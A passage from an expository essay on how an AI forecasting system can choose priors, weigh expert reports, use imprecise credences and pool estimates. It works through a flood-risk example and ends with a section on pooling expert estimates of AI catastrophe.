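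Other comparisons gave different results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prices on heavily traded markets, but the best blend of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, the same system was more accurate alone than when blended with the market price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with market prices from the date when each model's training data ended. The market prices were still more accurate, so newer information does not fully explain the human advantage there.

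A crowd can also be the weaker source. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) examined 16 weekly markets on influenza hospitalizations in the United States. The best blend of the market and an ensemble of specialist disease models gave the market no weight. This is a small sample from one flu season, but flood forecasting, like flu forecasting, has specialist models and long records, so a developer shouldn't assume that a market price would improve on the hydrologist's estimate.

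The developer can run the same calculation on the hydrologist's past forecasts. Suppose the flood system has a Brier score of 0.080, the hydrologist has 0.085, and the average product of their errors is 0.070. The best weight on the hydrologist is (0.080 − 0.070)/(0.080 + 0.085 − 2 × 0.070) = 0.40, and the blend scores 0.076, so the hydrologist improves the forecast despite being slightly less accurate than the system. The developer should estimate the weight on different years or rivers from those used to score the blend, and estimate it again whenever the model changes.

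## Judging whether the resulting beliefs are principled or arbitrary

Two teams could build the flood system for the same river, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still give a farmer very different numbers. Each row of the table changes one choice.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| The prior, given two independent reports of 30% | 0.20 leads to a flood probability of 0.42 | 0.05 leads to 0.78 |
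| Which second hydrologist to ask, with a prior of 0.10 | One who says 30% leads to 0.62 | One who says 5% leads to 0.17 |
| The partition, after a wet spring | "Flood" and "no flood" lead to 0.38 for crop failure | Adding the type of spring leads to 0.52 |
| The likelihood ratio of one "30%" report | 2 leads to 0.18 | 6 leads to 0.40 |
| Whether the 0.30 can change after a high gauge reading | If it can, it rises to 0.63 | If not, it stays at 0.30 |

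The designer can settle some of these choices with evidence, by checking weather records to see whether the spring was wet or asking the hydrologist whether the forecast used the gauge. A choice is arbitrary when it changes the answer and the designer has neither evidence nor a principle that favours it over the alternatives.

Any arbitrariness in the resulting beliefs comes from the inputs, because the updating rules leave little room for arbitrary choices. Once the designer has a partition, new probabilities for it and good grounds for rigidity, only Jeffrey's rule fits, and the smallest-change argument gives the same probabilities. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's accuracy argument supports a different rule, but only if rigidity is not a premise. But Jeffrey's rule gives the same 0.38 for crop failure whether the input of 0.30 came from a careful hydrologist or a random number generator.

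### Varying the prior

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different inputs, over the range a reasonable critic might defend. For the flood system, the obvious input to vary is the prior. With two independent reports of 30%, lowering the prior from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the resulting probability from 0.42 to 0.78, which is surprising at first.

This happens because each report already includes the river's usual flood rate. A hydrologist who says "30%" about a river that floods one year in five has found only a mild reason for concern, one that multiplies the odds of a flood by 1.7. To say "30%" about a river that floods one year in twenty, the hydrologist must have found evidence that multiplies the odds by 8.1. With two independent reports, the system applies the factor twice but starts from the low prior only once:

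- Prior of 0.20: 1/4 × 1.71² = 0.73, a probability of 0.42.
- Prior of 0.05: 1/19 × 8.14² = 3.49, a probability of 0.78.

With a single report the two effects cancel, and the answer is 0.30 whatever the prior.

The calculation assumes that the hydrologists started from the same prior as the system. Suppose instead that both hydrologists started from 10% and only the system's own prior is in doubt. Each report then multiplies the odds by 3.86 whatever the system's prior is, so a prior of 0.05 gives 0.44 and a prior of 0.20 gives 0.79. A higher prior now raises the result, whereas in the earlier calculation it lowered it. Before varying a prior, a designer therefore has to decide whether it describes the river, in which case the hydrologists presumably know it too, or only the system's own opinion.

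The next table varies both the prior and the overlap between the hydrologists' evidence, again measured by the correlation ρ. We assume the prior is shared.

| Prior | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Fully shared (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The prior matters a great deal if the hydrologists worked independently, but not at all if they used the same evidence. A designer who has time to investigate either the prior or how much the hydrologists' evidence overlaps, but not both, should therefore investigate the overlap.

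How much the spread matters also depends on the decision. The probability of crop failure ranges from 0.38 to 0.67 across the nine cells. If insurance costs 0.35 per unit of cover, the farmer should buy it in every cell. If it costs 0.70, the farmer should decline it in every cell. At 0.45, the farmer should buy in four cells and decline in five, so this is the only one of these three prices at which the farmer needs someone to defend the prior.

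### Looking for a neutral starting point

Bayesians disagree about whether there are any rules for choosing a prior. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) sorts them by which principles they accept beyond the laws of probability. Radical subjective Bayesians accept none. Moderate ones accept the principal principle, which requires credences to match known objective chances. Objective Bayesians also accept the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. In 2015 Hawthorne and colleagues argued that the moderate position is inconsistent because the principal principle entails the principle of indifference, but the 2017 paper denies the entailment.

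The principal principle is hard to fault where it applies. If an engineer has shown that a floodgate's random self-test fails one time in ten, the system should assign failure a probability of 0.10. But a hydrologist's 30% estimate for a river is an opinion, and adopting it requires a judgement about the hydrologist that the principle does not provide. A long flood record comes closer to a known chance, though someone still has to decide whether to include the years before the dam was built.

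The principle of indifference is meant to supply a prior when there is no record, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. It gives a flood a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "flood" and "no flood", but 2/3 if they are "no flood", "minor flood" and "major flood". Both figures are implausible for a real river, but more sensible attempts have the same problem. Suppose we know only that the river floods somewhere between once in 10 years and once in 100 years on average. If every interval from 10 to 100 years is equally likely, the average annual risk is 2.6%. If every annual risk from 1% to 10% is equally likely, it is 5.5%, even though the two ranges cover the same rivers. After two independent reports of 30%, the 2.6% prior leads to a probability of 87% and the 5.5% prior leads to 76%.

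*Bayesian Epistemology* describes two responses. The philosopher Roger White argues that the inputs are at fault, since we cannot be equally ignorant about both descriptions if the two judgements contradict each other. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for priors that stay the same under a change of units or coordinates. Here, their approach suggests spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the risk, which gives 3.9% under both descriptions. This is an improvement, but the designer still chose the limits of 10 and 100 years.

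Arguments from accuracy do not establish indifference either. Leitgeb and Pettigrew need a strong extra assumption to derive equal credences, and they say this assumption "may be read as begging the question".

The Scientist AI project makes the most ambitious proposal for a neutral prior. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral", such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's prior probability. Such a prior can assign probabilities even when a question has no symmetry and no record of frequencies, and it builds in most scientists' preference for simple explanations.

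But the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose a model in which the flood risk is the same every year takes 10 bits, and a model in which the risk depends on whether the spring is wet takes 16 bits because its description must define a wet spring. The prior odds are then 64 to 1 in favour of the constant risk. In a language with a ready-made symbol for "wet spring", the second model might take only 12 bits, and the odds would fall to 4 to 1. If the river's records favour the second model by a factor of 16, a system using the first language gives that model a probability of 0.20, while a system using the other language gives it 0.80.

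A partial answer is that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, a fixed program can translate one into the other, so the two description lengths differ by at most that program's length, and enough data will overcome the difference. But a 100-bit translator allows the priors to differ by a factor of 2^100, and the data on one river may not be enough to overcome that.

"Neutral" also has a narrower meaning in the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to favour hypotheses for how well they might explain the data, and never for the consequences of deploying the resulting predictor. This requirement is sensible, but many different priors meet it. Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest predictor can still be mistaken because of a bad prior.

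### Whether evidence corrects the prior

A debatable prior can affect estimates for a long time when data arrive slowly, which weakens the common defence that it will soon stop mattering. Suppose one system starts as if it had seen one flood in ten years, and another as if it had seen four. Their estimates of the annual flood risk are 0.10 and 0.40. After ten years of real observations with two floods, the estimates are 0.15 and 0.30. After 100 years with 20 floods in total, they are 0.19 and 0.22.

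*Bayesian Epistemology* attributes to John Maynard Keynes the complaint that the long run may be too long, and to Carnap the related objection that a guarantee about the long run does not settle what to believe now. Defenders of such guarantees can treat eventual correction as a minimum requirement for a prior and add other norms. This seems right, but a farmer who has to decide about insurance in April will rely mostly on those other norms.

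Evidence must also be able to change the belief. It can't change a probability that is held fixed or one that starts at zero. Bengio and colleagues avoid zeros by requiring the prior to give every causal model they consider a nonzero probability.

Two systems that adopt the same expert probability can still disagree about related events, because Jeffrey's rule leaves their conditional probabilities unchanged. Suppose both adopt the hydrologist's 30% for a flood, but one puts the probability of crop failure at 0.80 with a flood and 0.20 without, while the other puts it at 0.50 and 0.40. Their overall probabilities of crop failure are then 0.38 and 0.43. However many flood forecasts they receive, their conditional probabilities will not move closer together without evidence about crops.

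Huttegger gives a more general result in work on whether rational disagreement can last. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows when people who condition on the same evidence come to agree and stay in agreement. Huttegger extends it to Jeffrey updates on evidence that is uncertain but "solid", and finds that agreement does not generally follow when the evidence is "fluid". A forecast that the hydrologist revises every week seems closer to fluid, so a designer who relies on Jeffrey's rule should not assume that the influence of the priors will fade.

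For some problems, also, no method can guarantee reaching the truth. Belot examines a family of these in *Objectivity and Bias* and argues that Bayesian approaches rule out humility about one's prospects of success in certain situations. If Belot is right, a Bayesian system may be confident that the evidence will eventually lead it to the truth, but that confidence comes from the disputed prior and so cannot independently support it.

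### Deciding whom to trust

The system can count how often floods followed a hydrologist's forecast of "30%" without sharing the hydrologist's theory of rivers. Such track records seem to be the best protection against arbitrary trust, though interpreting them also requires a prior. The earlier estimate of 0.32 for a new hydrologist depended on adding 20 imaginary forecasts based on other hydrologists. Adding four would have given 0.44, and adding 100 would have given 0.27.

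The designer can choose the number by measuring how much hydrologists differ from one another, but must first decide who counts as a comparable hydrologist. An adviser could help, though the system would then have to decide how far to trust the adviser. This regress has no natural end, because any evidence about a source comes from a source that must be assessed too.

The regress matters less for the flood system as the hydrologist's record grows. Suppose floods follow 600 of the first 1,000 reports of "30%". The estimate is then 0.60 with four imaginary forecasts and 0.57 with 100. Few decisions will depend on that difference, so the designer can stop there without answering the philosophical question.

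Track records help much less with events that have never happened. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and many short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 of the 172 questions, the first with known answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and views about long-term risks were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters did not consistently favour any one view, so a designer can't choose between the views by picking the better forecasters. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasts, since nobody knows yet which of those were good.

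From the same results, a system deciding how much to trust superforecasters and domain experts about AI risk could get different weights depending on whether it counted all 38 questions or only the four on AI. Over all 38, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, but the superforecasters were less so. The experts did better on AI progress. They had given a probability of 8.6% to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against the superforecasters' 2.3%, and they also gave higher probabilities to the results on three AI benchmarks. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of these four outcomes, then multiplying the ratios, gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That figure overstates the evidence, because the four outcomes reflect one surprise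 about the speed of AI progress.

The choice of panel can also make the resulting belief arbitrary. Suppose 20 hydrologists know the river, of whom ten would say 30% and ten would say 5%. A levee builder could assemble a panel of five that unanimously says 30%, and a property developer could assemble one that unanimously says 5%. Each could truthfully call their panel qualified experts. Random selection prevents most of this, since five hydrologists chosen at random would be unanimous only 3% of the time. But it does not determine who belongs among the 20. If the list also included climate modellers, insurers and people who have farmed the flood plain for forty years, the typical answer could change again.

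### The subjective Bayesian reply

Subjective Bayesians accept much of this but deny that it is a defect. *Bayesian Epistemology* describes their position as permitting every coherent prior. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan report that these Bayesians, also called personalists, consider coherence necessary and sufficient for rational belief, and typically add that rational people will come to agree over time. A thesis by de Canson considers the radical version, on which the only norm is that agents ought to be logically omniscient.

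On this view, every prior rests on some earlier judgement, but critics can reasonably demand that the system's probabilities be consistent with one another and that evidence be able to change them. The flood system can meet both demands because it keeps a single table, gives no live possibility a probability of zero and does not clamp.

Coherence alone permits some very odd systems, though. *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that someone who has seen a hundred black ravens can coherently become less confident that the next one will be black. A flood system could likewise be coherent and yet lower its estimate of next year's risk after every flood. It might even correct itself after enough wet years, but a farmer would be right to reject it long before then.

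So the reply works against a critic who demands a uniquely correct prior. According to *Bayesian Epistemology*, many prominent objective Bayesians, including Carnap and Jaynes, are not committed to one. The reply is weaker as a defence of a system that other people have to rely on. Someone who asks why the prior is 0.05 and not 0.20 deserves a better answer than that both are coherent. For a river, the answer is usually a flood record, which subjective and objective Bayesians would both use, so their dispute matters in practice mainly where records are thin.

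### Ranges in place of single numbers

If nothing favours any particular prior between 0.05 and 0.20, the system can run the calculation for the whole range instead of choosing a single prior. After two independent forecasts of a 30% chance of a flood, it would report a probability between 0.42 and 0.78.

Keynes gave the classic motivation for representing beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. One urn holds five white balls and five black ones, and another holds ten white and black balls in unknown proportions. The principle of indifference gives a probability of 0.5 for drawing white from either urn, which hides the difference in what we know. Some Bayesians would use a set of functions that all give 0.5 for the first urn but cover the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second. They count something as the agent's judgement only if every function in the set agrees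 on it.

A system that uses probability ranges needs a new account of deference, because the expert may have a range too. Molinari (2025), in *Deference principles for imprecise credences*, compares two principles. Pointwise Reflection requires your range for a proposition to lie inside the expert's range, given what the expert's range is. Identity Reflection requires you to adopt the expert's entire set of probability functions if you know what it is. Molinari proves that Pointwise Reflection is weaker.

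Someone can satisfy Pointwise Reflection while deferring to an expert only in a weak sense. For example, Lucy reads only newspapers that favour the Democrats. If the polls look good for the Democrats, the papers report it and Lucy is 90% confident that they will win. If the papers don't mention the polls, she has almost no evidence, and her probabilities for a Democratic win range from 0.01 to 0.99. Martha and Stewart both defer to Lucy when she is confident. When she isn't, Martha adopts the same wide range, while Stewart settles on exactly 0.5. Stewart satisfies Pointwise Reflection because his number lies within Lucy's range, but as Molinari says, he defers in a weaker sense than Martha. He either has evidence that Lucy lacks or is more willing than Lucy to form definite opinions on scarce evidence.

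A program can easily behave like Stewart. If a hydrologist says "somewhere between 5% and 55%" and the program stores only the midpoint, 0.30, it loses the hydrologist's uncertainty, so it should store both ends of the range. Molinari's results also assume that experts are certain of their own credences, and a hydrologist who gives a range offhand may not be.

Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number also has drawbacks. In a variant of an example by White, your credence in some claim is between 0.4 and 0.6, and Jack, who knows whether the claim is true, paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads. If the claim is true, he writes "true" on the heads side and "false" on the tails side. If it is false, he does the reverse. You toss the coin and "true" lands face up. The coin has then landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads, which was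 precisely 0.5, spreads to between 0.4 and 0.6. The same spread results if "false" lands face up, so looking at the coin was certain to make your credence in heads less precise.

Results like this affect decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved that it is never reasonable for an agent with precise credences to pay to avoid free evidence. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, notes that with imprecise credences it sometimes is, at least on the standard treatment of sequences of decisions. A flood system with imprecise credences could therefore pay to leave a gauge unread, which an engineer would not want.

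A very wide range of priors can also fail to narrow after new evidence. If the prior for a flood runs from 0.001 to 0.999, a gauge reading with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves it to between 0.004 and 0.9997. This problem is called belief inertia. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) treats it as one of several puzzles that constraints on the whole set of probability functions can solve. A designer can avoid the most severe cases by using only priors that someone would seriously defend, which for the river could mean an informative range such as 0.05 to 0.20 instead of 0.001 to 0.999.

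### Correcting the prior and publishing its sources

If the prior comes from an AI model, a developer can sometimes correct it against data before using it. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (Choi and O'Hagan, 2026) considers a statistician who has few real observations and an AI model that can generate plausible extra ones. Using the generated data as a prior makes the estimate less variable but introduces the model's errors. Choi and O'Hagan therefore first adjust the generated data to agree better with a sample of cases whose true outcomes are known. For a single measured quantity, they recommend shifting the AI's values to match the distribution in that sample while keeping their order.

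The paper gives a formula for the remaining bias, which is simple for an average. If the generated data carry γ times the weight of the real data, then

bias = γ/(1 + γ) × (average of the generated data − true average).

Suppose a model generates data with a regional flood rate of 20% when the true rate is 10%. With equal weights (γ = 1), the prior raises the estimate by 5 percentage points. Reducing γ to 1/4 cuts the bias to 2 points but loses much of the benefit of the extra data. Correcting the generated data addresses the error directly. After correction against 100 known river-years, the generated average would typically be within about 3 points of the truth, and the bias in the estimate within about 1.5 points. Choi and O'Hagan report less bias with corrected priors, and better predictions in a skin-disease classification task.

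This prior is principled because its strength is explicit and its errors can be measured. It requires known outcomes of the same kind as the one in question, so it can help with questions about the region's rivers but not with an event that has no precedent.

Publishing the origin of each input works even when there are no data. The source details in the Scientist AI's records, for example, should help it weight sources by reliability. Bengio and colleagues also say that the system could return a probability together with the intermediate statements it used to reach it. A flood system could publish its prior and the records behind it, the rule for choosing experts and the names of any who declined, each expert's original report, and the overlap it assumes between reports. A reader who knows that a probability of 0.62 came from two reports of 30%, a prior of 0.10 and an assumption of independence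 can replace the assumption and get 0.40, which a reader who sees only the 0.62 can't do. Publication doesn't remove any arbitrary choices, but it lets readers see them.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe have all these difficulties. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. In another study, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.0038. There is no record of past cases to check these estimates against.

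If a system receives ten estimates, each equal to one of the two groups' figures, the result depends on who is on the panel and how the system averages them.

| Panel | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sceptics, 1 concerned | 0.026 | 0.0018 |
| 5 sceptics, 5 concerned | 0.126 | 0.018 |
| 1 sceptic, 9 concerned | 0.225 | 0.157 |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. With equal numbers from each group, the choice of averaging rule alone changes the result by a factor of seven. It made almost no difference for two hydrologists who said 30% and 60%, because their estimates were much closer together.

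Lohn objects to asking for a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you can be sure that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who wanted a single probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen. Lohn wants experts to say separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much they don't know, as three numbers that add up to 1.

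The same probability can then stand for very different opinions, because Lohn calculates it from the ratio of the numbers for and against. An expert who says 0.25 might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The sceptics and the concerned group could agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe, at 0.0005, and differ only about the case against it and how much is unknown. It would be worth asking the two extra questions needed to find out.

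Combining the experts' answers brings back the arbitrary choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the standard Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that this variation between techniques is an important shortcoming.

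The figure of 0.042 also depends on a hidden prior, because the formula for independent experts gives that result only with a prior of 0.50. With a prior of 0.10, the same two reports give 0.28, and with a prior of 0.01 they give 0.81, for the same reason that a lower prior raised the flood probability. Nobody has anything like a flood record for choosing between these priors, and the experts are not independent anyway, because they have read many of the same arguments. Lohn's vocabulary describes what experts think better, but it does not solve the problem of choosing a prior.

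A system that receives such estimates has no good reason to adopt any of them as its own credence. It can store them as reports, labelled by group, and check which decisions depend on them. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk. If it costs a ten-thousandth as much as a catastrophe, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 0.0002, so the sceptics, the median superforecaster and the concerned group should all support it. If it costs a hundredth as much, the threshold is 0.02, and only the concerned group should support it. The answer then depends on which panel is chosen, and the system should tell the people responsible that instead of giving them an average.
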